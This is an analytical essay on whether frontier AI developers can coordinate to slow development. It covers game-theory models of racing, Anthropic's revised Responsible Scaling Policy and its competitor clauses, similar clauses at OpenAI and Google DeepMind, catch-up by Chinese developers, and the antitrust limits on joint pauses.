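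If agents from one country attacked computers in the other, an official could use a hotline to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The hotline doesn't limit what either country builds. In September, according to ABC News, Amodei had described three possible levels of agreement. Reporting incidents falls short of even the easiest, which would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, which he compared to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

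Britain has proposed a compact on AI for the G20, the group of large economies. The United States and China, the two most important governments missing from the Paris call, both belong to the G20 and could join such an agreement, but the proposal does not bind either of them.

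## Why a developer may not slow down unless its rivals do

In their July 2026 letter on pacing, the employees said competition pressures companies not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Developers could instead be in a situation where each would gladly slow down if it were sure the others would too. Voluntary commitments can solve this second problem, but not a prisoner's dilemma. Which situation developers face depends largely on how bad they think a disaster would be.

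### A game with invented numbers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each earns 5. If one races while the other slows down, the racer earns 8 and the other earns 1. If both race, each earns 4. Racing also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would cost both developers the same amount, L:

payoff = earnings − chance of disaster × L

All of these numbers are invented. The table gives one developer's payoff for three values of L.

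| Its choice | Rival's choice | Earnings | Chance of disaster | Payoff if L = 20 | Payoff if L = 50 | Payoff if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 5 | 2% | 4.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Slow | 8 | 10% | 6 | 3 | −2 |
| Slow | Race | 1 | 10% | −1 | −4 | −9 |
| Race | Race | 4 | 14% | 1.2 | −3 | −10 |

At L = 20, a developer that races gets 6 instead of 4.6 if its rival slows down, and 1.2 instead of −1 if its rival also races. The developers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1.2 each, although each would get 4.6 if both slowed down.

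At L = 50, a developer does best by matching its rival. If the rival slows down, the developer gets 4 by slowing down and 3 by racing; if the rival races, the developer gets −4 by slowing down and −3 by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. At L = 100, slowing down is better whatever the rival does.

Racing earns a developer 3 more whatever its rival does, but it adds 8 percentage points of risk if the rival has slowed down and only 4 if the rival is already racing. Racing therefore stops being worthwhile when L exceeds 37.5 (3 ÷ 0.08) against a rival that has slowed down, and 75 (3 ÷ 0.04) against one that is racing. The game changes type at these two values. Slowing down alone is harder to justify because the rival has already created most of the danger.

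The three cases differ only in the size of the loss. Evidence that convinced both developers that L was 50 rather than 20 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, without any change in the technology or the market. This is one way agreement about a risk (premise 3) could lead to joint action (premise 4). But both developers have to be convinced, because one that believes L is 50 will still race if it knows that its rival believes L is 20 and will therefore race.

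Promises and checking matter most in the middle case, L = 50. At L = 20, each developer would gain by breaking a promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own. Detecting the breach would help only if a penalty followed, and the penalty would have to exceed 2.2 to make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. At L = 100, each would slow down without a promise. At L = 50, a developer should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. At L = 40, it would need to be 87.5% sure, and at L = 70 only about 7% sure. An outside evaluator who could confirm that the rival had slowed down might therefore be enough to persuade a developer to do the same.

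Some chief executives have talked as if they were in the middle case. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would back a pause if all his competitors were certain to join, and he answered "I think so". Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

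Their answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather have everyone slow down than have everyone race, but they would cheat once the others had slowed down. No frontier developer has yet had to choose whether to keep racing after its rivals slowed down.

L is also the developer's own loss, which can be much smaller than the public's. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a company without enough assets to pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. If an accident would do $1 trillion of damage and the company is worth $200 billion, its owners would bear at most a fifth of the loss. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also points out that one developer's disaster could damage the whole industry's reputation. Careful companies therefore have an interest in how their rivals behave, though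 this shared risk gives a careless company little reason to change.

### Earlier theory

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. In this model, extra teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The modeled danger also grows when teams know more about one another.

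That last result concerns information about a rival's progress rather than about whether it has slowed down, so it counts less against outside evaluators than it seems to. A team may cut corners if it learns that its rival is only slightly ahead, but it has a reason to slow down if it learns that its rival has done so. An evaluator could avoid some of the corner-cutting by reporting only whether a company is within an agreed limit, and not how close it is to its next model.

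In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined competition between AI developers without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The title reflects a shift in emphasis from how a race goes wrong to how competitors might cooperate. Later writers have argued over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma (L = 20) or a problem of trust (L = 50).

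Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that it can be either. They model two countries that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically important work. In the model, a country that chooses to race and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow the harm to a country from losing control to be greater than the benefit of a safe victory.

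Their formulas give thresholds much like those in the invented game. In one case, two equally capable countries are in a race where the loser gets nothing, and there is fairly little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Both countries race if the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each pauses only if the other does. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser got 30% of the value of winning, the first threshold would fall to about 0.8. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause easier to reach even if nobody became more worried about the risk.

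When one country is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible. The leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe, while the other country sees a chance to overtake it and races. Roussel and colleagues think that growing concern about AI is making a mutual pause more plausible, but acknowledge that the conditions for one still appear limited. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and their paper has not been peer reviewed.

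### One company's restraint compared with a rule for all

None of these models shows how much safety one company could achieve by slowing down alone. The economist Li Gan (2026) tries to calculate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model has three equally matched developers and covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. In the main case, safety research gets a fixed 5%.

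The results depend on four assumptions:

- A catastrophe caused by any of the developers destroys the value of all three.
- The developers compete for a commercial prize. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with 33% if all three finish together.
- Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.
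- At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

If one of three developers took an extra month to finish, it would lose about 0.25% of its value because its income would arrive later, and about 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize. Its delay would reduce only its own third of the danger, so the 2.75% loss would be worthwhile only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total hazard by three times as much, or about 8.3 percentage points. (The hazard is a running total of monthly risks, which isn't quite the same as the final probability.) If a rule delayed all three together, nobody's chance of winning would change, so a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

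| What the developers do | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race, with 5% spent on safety | 50% | 75.0% |
| All race, with 25% spent on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One almost stops research and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All follow a rule that delays them by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| All follow a rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 5.8% |

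If the unlimited rule also required each developer to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the risk would fall to 4.1%. The same share leaves the risk at 53.6% while the developers are still racing, partly because they respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capabilities. Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race in this model because it sets no limit on speed.

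The case where only one developer is restrained is the most relevant to unilateral commitments. That developer's rivals slow down a little, from 50% to 35%, but the risk falls only to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction the same limit would bring if it applied to every developer. A milder limit of 10% on research gives a similar result, with a risk of 68% if one developer accepts it and 52% if all do.

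Gan doesn't calculate the risk if only two of the three developers took part. Averaging the three developers' hazards, as the model does, gives a risk of about 40% if the third keeps racing at its old speed. By this measure, partial participation is well worth having, though much less effective than a rule for all developers.

This estimate may be too favourable, because each developer in the model accounts for a third of the danger. If the danger comes mainly from the world's most advanced AI system, a developer in second place can stop entirely without making anyone much safer, and the leader's restraint would help only until a rival passed it.

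These figures are outputs of a model, not forecasts. Gan assumed the 75% risk and the speed of the race, so the model can't show that either is right. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a rule that binds every developer lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. Surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5% to 10%, but at risks below about 12%, the developers in the model would race at least as fast even with no prize to compete for. The best rule is also extreme, since it nearly halts research and makes the takeoff period last 69 months. The model leaves out what customers would lose by waiting. The limit of one year's delay is closer to anything developers have discussed, and it leaves a 47% risk.

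### When a leader can afford to pause

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and keep to it. In practice, a company can slow down, watch how its rivals respond and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time.

The highest safe capability rises at a steady rate as researchers learn more about safety. There is no risk while the more advanced company stays at or below this level, but above it, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Each company cares only about its own profits, which grow with its capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows.

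One set of numbers from the paper shows how the incentives work. Safety advances at half the speed of a company that is racing. Each unit of capability raises a company's profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. If both companies race instead of keeping to the safe level, each gains capability faster by half a unit, and its profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If only one races, its profits grow faster by 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the rate of disaster above the safe level is constant, there are three possibilities:

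- **Below 0.5**, the companies can't sustain pacing, because each would rather race.
- **Between 0.5 and 1**, they may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **Above 1**, always racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

The middle range again resembles the assurance game, but here the companies can respond to each other. A leader gives up its advantage in return for lasting safety by slowing to the safe speed until the other company catches up, and then both continue at that speed. This works only if the follower also slows down when it draws level. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that will never slow down gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 from racing at once. The leader therefore races, though the difference is only about 1.5%.

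A leader's pause also becomes harder to sustain as its models get further above the safe level. Safety research then takes longer to catch up, and the company's existing models remain risky in the meantime. If the gap is large enough, the leader prefers to keep racing. Companies that wait until the danger is obvious may therefore find that slowing down is no longer in their interest.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain when risks are intermediate. Suppose a company can hide a new model for six months before releasing it. If it secretly races while its rival paces at half speed, it will be the equivalent of three months of full-speed research ahead when the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo that lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for intermediate risks, companies can keep pacing only if the delay before rivals learn of new models stays within a certain limit.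 They suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress on unreleased models. Anthropic's unreleased models accounted for the recent acceleration that METR measured, so a rival that watched only public releases would have missed it.

*Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper, models a company that can't restart once it stops and may face a rival that will never stop. If the companies trust each other only moderately, faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Very fast detection solves this problem. A shared date for stopping might also help, since neither company would have to go first.

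Both papers leave out facts that could change the answer. They model only two companies and don't allow new competitors to enter. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety improves at the same rate whatever the companies do, and both know exactly where the safe level is. Real developers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, so two companies that sincerely wanted to slow down could still accuse each other of going too fast. But the companies in these models care only about profits. Executives who also care about harm to the public would find it easier to slow down.

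### Whether Chinese and open-weight developers would catch up

Critics say Chinese companies would catch up even if every American developer agreed to slow down. Roussel and colleagues report that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that banning superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Axios reports a similar fear among American companies and officials, who see the gap narrowing because of models that anyone can download.

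How much time rivals would gain from a pause depends on the size of the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates this lead at four to eight months, based on judgement rather than measurement. It also estimates that a follower would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped completely.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why the second figure can be larger than the first. A follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. Suppose the follower is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, 8 from learning and 2 from its own research. At that rate, it would catch up in six months. But if learning always closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, it will bring only 4 points a month when the gap is 30 and almost nothing near the end, so catching up will take about 12 months.

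Slowing the leaders also slows the followers, which weakens the objection. In Gan's main scenario, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. An agreement among American companies alone would therefore also slow companies that never signed it. However, that percentage follows from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it directly. If Chinese developers depend mainly on their own research, a six-month lead gives the United States little more than six months.

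Supporters of pacing can also try to lengthen the catch-up time. Export controls on advanced chips are meant to slow the follower's own research, while better protection of model weights and research secrets reduces what it can learn from the leader. In the 60-point example, halving either source of progress would extend the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16 and a half. Computing power makes an even larger difference in Gan's full model, where a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months instead of 12. These calculations show how much effective controls could delay a follower, but not how well the existing ones work.

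In this model, a pause by the leading country alone can reduce the risk of global catastrophe almost as much as a pause by both countries. The risk is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. But the low figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes the takeoff period, for example because it can then protect everyone. A 24-month pause by both countries leaves a risk of 7% with that assumption and 79% without it. The case for pausing alone therefore depends heavily on what the first country to finish could do about the other's AI.

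American companies could also slow down only so far without losing their lead over China. In Gan's main scenario, the leader must keep about 0.86% of its computing power in capability research to be sure of staying ahead. The best rule for three American companies in Gan's other paper allows only 0.06%, so the follower would eventually overtake them. The rule with a maximum delay of one year allows 7.7% and would preserve the lead. American companies acting alone therefore cannot reach the low risk of 5.8% and also be sure of staying ahead of China.

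A cap on monthly risk slows the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. In Gan's scenario, such a cap makes the leader's own AI safer but increases the risk to the world.

An agreement with China would avoid some of these problems, and it wouldn't require perfect inspection. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and resumes the race. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating no better than complying. Safety would require a much higher chance of detection, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

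The agreement would also get harder to maintain if both countries kept adding computing power during the pause, because a secret programme could catch up faster each year. The follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months under Gan's assumed monitoring costs, or for 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. Those costs exclude the security risk of letting a rival inspect one's data centres, and similar risks have made arms control difficult in the past. The follower might also refuse to sign, because a pause would keep it in second place.

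Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make it harder for developers to slow down because foreign rivals can learn from what they publish. Openness might also reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model of three companies, competitors that immediately published all their findings would have no reason to race, because none could get ahead. Actual releases come late, however, and companies keep much of their research private.

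An incomplete agreement also helps more against some dangers than others. If the worry is that people will lose control of the most advanced AI, the few companies that can build it could reduce the risk by slowing down together, as long as they kept their lead. If the worry is biological weapons, a pause by those companies can't remove a dangerous model that people can already download. If no such model is available yet, the pause might delay its release by some months, because it would also slow the developers that learn from the leaders. Governments could use that time to prepare.

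## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that would slow down only if its rivals did could say so in its safety framework. Some frameworks already contain a competitor clause, which makes a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. A developer can use such a clause to offer rivals a deal ("I will if you will"), but the clause can also let it weaken its safeguards as soon as one rival is careless.

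### How Anthropic reversed its default

Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund explain that under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. But it still started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them.

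Version 3.0, from February 2026, reversed this. For future models, Anthropic now starts from a lower level of safeguards and promises more only if its rivals are careful too or if Anthropic itself has a clear lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

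Gan's model of three developers supports only part of this argument. In the model, the risk still falls if one developer nearly halts, though much less than it would under a rule for all three. A pause would make the world less safe only if the careful developer's research and influence prevented more danger than its own models created. Anthropic believes this might be the case, but outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

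### One row of the table

The new policy contains a table of four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. The row on new weapons, as it stands in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), shows how far apart the two can be:

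| | New chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Capability | A well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Anthropic's own plan | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use; advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats |
| Recommendation for the industry | A strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights |
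| Gap | Protection of the weights against states, and a duty to show that the safeguards would stop well-resourced attackers |

Suppose a state weapons programme has money and recent PhDs but lacks a specialist. Under Anthropic's plan, classifiers should block the programme's questions. But if the programme's hackers steal the model's weights, they can run it without classifiers. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security mainly against non-state attackers, and in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. The industry-wide recommendation would probably require security at about SL4, a RAND level that Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states.

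Anthropic rewrote the capability in this row in May 2026, after conceding that many models met the original wording if read literally. It replaced "significantly help" with a harder test, that the model can substitute for a scarce expert, and lowered the level of harm required from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat that concerned it, which is plausible. But a rival that had copied the February threshold would have had an outdated version within about three months.

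### Security that no company can provide alone

Premise 5 of the original argument was that joint action would come before models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone. The clearest example is RAND's SL5, a standard for protecting model weights against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Anthropic, citing RAND, said this level of security was not yet possible and would likely need government help.

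Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that by early 2028 models would reach capabilities that seemed to call for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Any government help would therefore have to start well before 2028.

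But SL5 doesn't prove that Anthropic's promise to pause was impossible to keep. A company may be unable to protect a very dangerous model from the most capable states, but it can always decide not to build the model, though it would then fall behind the frontier. The case for dropping the pause therefore depends on competition, and the limits of security engineering matter only because Anthropic wants to keep up with its rivals.

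Joint action could also make the security problem easier. Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to protect their model weights from one another, and if the most capable states joined, companies could prepare for weaker attackers. This would work only if members trusted one another not to steal, and the recommendation doesn't explain how they would establish that trust. Anthropic's recommendations also go only to about SL4, so an industry that followed them all would still lack the higher level of security that Anthropic described as out of reach.

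### When Anthropic must delay

The promises to delay appear in an appendix on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research. In version 3.4, a company crosses that threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed.

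METR's estimate for Anthropic, about 1.9 times the previous rate, is close to that line, and Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. If she is right, these terms are no longer about a distant future:

- **If Anthropic is ahead**, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment until it does. This applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and only until it "no longer believe[s]" it has a significant lead.
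- **If all its competitors are careful**, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can. It needs strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- **If one competitor has a better safeguard** at comparable cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay.

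Anthropic doesn't say how large a "significant" lead is. Suppose it is eight months ahead of its rivals, needs nine months to make a model safe, and considers any lead above three months significant. If it stops development completely and its rivals advance at a steady speed, its lead falls to three months after five months, and its duty to delay ends. It may then resume development with four months of safety work unfinished.

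Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are within weeks of one another. One rival can show its models are safe and the other can't. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't ahead and not all its competitors are careful. This is close to the normal state of the industry, as Amodei describes it, and it is also the situation in which competition puts the most pressure on safety.

Under the old policy, Anthropic had to add safeguards when it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under the appendix, it has to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it may go ahead if it is unsure. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information.

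In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the policy's current text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The company's six-week delay in November was such a choice, and rivals could not have predicted it from the policy.

### Goals, reports and reviewers

Anthropic replaced some of its hard commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on. Karnofsky defends this change from experience, arguing that the ASL-3 requirement to make models resist misuse was ambitious but achievable and got many parts of the company to cooperate. The ASL-4 requirements, he says, were so daunting that they produced little urgency.

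By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching research projects on unusually strong security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than achieving the security it is meant to provide, so this is only weak evidence that public goals can replace a threat to stop. However, Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals.

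The company also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it sells and some that it uses only internally. Each report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic can still use a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead, comparing the danger from its own models with the danger that other companies' models create anyway. In 2023 it deliberately excluded competitors' models from such comparisons.

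Marginal analysis can miss a risk that several companies create together. In the earlier example of 100 attempted attacks a year, one succeeds without AI and three succeed with an unguarded model. If two companies sell such models and attackers can switch freely between them, removing just one model prevents no attacks. Each company can then truthfully say that its own product adds no risk, even though the two products together cause two additional successful attacks a year.

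Anthropic has added some protection against this. If marginal analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must approve the report. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to seek regulation. A government could learn from such a report that a leading developer considers the industry dangerous. But Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause the same reaction as a pause would.

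Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't properly judge the conclusions. The reviewers see an almost complete version and may publish criticism, but they can't block a release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand a review and to approve the reviewers. In July, it reduced the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was highly sensitive.

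### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in version 2, dated 15 April 2025. Under this clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI set four conditions for doing so. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

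The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because governments and other developers would at least learn that standards were falling. The condition about overall risk is weaker, for the same reason that marginal analysis is. Once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, attackers can use that one, and OpenAI could plausibly conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer but allows it to come close. If OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival blocked 20%, OpenAI could drop to 30% and still be more protective than the rival.

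OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Constantin also put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival without such monitoring would have a considerable cost advantage, which would give OpenAI more reason to use its clause.

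Google DeepMind is much less specific. It states that its measures protect society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. This correctly explains why one company's safeguards have limited value, but a rival can't learn from the statement alone what Google DeepMind would do if others met that standard or failed to.

### Assurance or permission

A conditional promise can reassure a rival only if the rival knows what the condition is, who must meet it and how anyone will check. The table shows whether each clause makes these three things clear.

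| Clause | Condition | Who must meet it | Who checks | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when ahead | No highly capable model soon | Every competitor | Anthropic | Commits Anthropic to use a lead for safety, but offers rivals no deal |
| Anthropic, when all are careful | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will | Anthropic, using its best efforts | A weak assurance |
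| Anthropic, when a rival has a better safeguard | A significant improvement at comparable cost | Any one competitor | Anthropic | An assurance about individual safeguards, with no duty to delay |
| OpenAI | Release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Any one competitor | OpenAI | Permission to relax, with limits |
| Google DeepMind | Similar levels of protection | All relevant organizations | Not specified | Too vague to be either |

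Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors comes closest to an assurance, but a rival would struggle to use it because a single careless developer is enough to cancel it. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four would be careful is only 41%.

The promise also has a problem with timing. If two developers adopt the same clause and neither can yet show that its models are safe, both can keep racing without breaking their word, because each has to act only once the other has shown that its models are safe. In the assurance game, by contrast, each developer slows down because it expects the other to do so at the same time. A clause could get closer to this by setting a date and naming the rivals involved. For example, a developer might promise to hold its next training run below a stated size from 1 March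 if three named rivals had accepted the same limit by then and an outside evaluator could confirm that all four were keeping to it.

Karnofsky saw the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thought that solving a coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism. He was wary of stricter terms because companies know little about one another's safeguards, or about models their rivals use only internally. That is a reason not to rely on guesses and to let evaluators supply the missing information.

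### Whether Anthropic should have dropped the pause

The best argument for the change is that Anthropic no longer expected to keep its promise. Williams and Freund set out three options and prefer the third. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would leave it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else.

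The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission might require very expensive safeguards or a halt. This matters for premise 2, because a company can't provide clear evidence of danger if it is punished for finding any. A Risk Report without automatic consequences should be easier to write honestly.

Karnofsky added that a pause would probably not change rivals' behaviour. He thought some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity. In the invented game, these companies would be players who judge the loss from a disaster too small to justify stopping, whatever Anthropic does. He also expected the public to see a company that stopped without compelling evidence as alarmist. He argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

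Critics replied that a conditional policy gives others no fixed standard to judge a company by. Under the old policy, employees, legislators and rivals could compare Anthropic's conduct with a standard that didn't change when another company behaved badly. Now they have to know how large Anthropic's lead is and how safe its competitors are before they can tell whether it has broken a promise. One critic also objected to treating "careful" as a permanent quality of certain companies, because a company stops being careful when it speeds up to match a careless rival.

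Some also asked why Anthropic didn't keep the old policy until it had to use the exception. Karnofsky considered this but leaned against it, because he thought the old requirements were already distorting the company's safety planning. Waiting would have had a clear advantage for joint action, because Anthropic would have had to point to a particular rival and danger when it relaxed its safeguards, which would have given governments something definite to respond to.

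The honesty argument justifies withdrawing a promise that Anthropic didn't intend to keep, but it doesn't require replacing it with one as weak as the one in the appendix. In November, Anthropic showed that it could delay pretraining for six weeks without waiting for its rivals. It could promise a delay of that length whenever a model crossed a stated threshold. Such a promise would commit Anthropic to far less than an open-ended pause, but it would be credible, and outsiders could see whether the delay happened.

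Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative, mainly because losing the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the Roadmap and Risk Reports, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. The loss of the pause troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would carry it out. They concluded that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

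They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They argued that if the problem really is one of collective action, then by its own reasoning Anthropic must push harder for regulation than it had done by March 2026.

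## Whether antitrust law allows developers to agree

American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, allows each developer to slow down on its own, but developers that agree to slow down together may break the law. A developer's promise to slow down reassures rivals most when it names them, sets a date and lets someone check that the developer is keeping it. The same details could help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an illegal agreement.

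### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Someone who sues under Section 1 has to show that companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

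Companies can make an agreement without signing anything, but behaving alike isn't enough to prove one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to state facts that suggest an agreement, even when competitors have acted in the same way. Suppose Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, and OpenAI delays its own after reading the news. Neither has broken Section 1 if each decided for itself, but if they promised each other the delays beforehand, they have made an agreement. A judge recently relied on a similar distinction when publishers claimed that Google had in effect agreed to send them readers in return for their content. Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* reports his answer that "an expectation is not an agreement".

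Courts judge agreements under one of two tests, and the choice of test usually decides the case. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that judges consider what the restraint is, its history and why the companies adopted it. Other agreements, including price fixing, bid rigging and agreements among competitors to limit output, are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

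A joint slowdown can look like an agreement to limit output. If three cement makers agree to produce 10% less, builders pay more for cement. Similarly, subscribers pay the same price for older models when three AI developers agree to hold back their next ones. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

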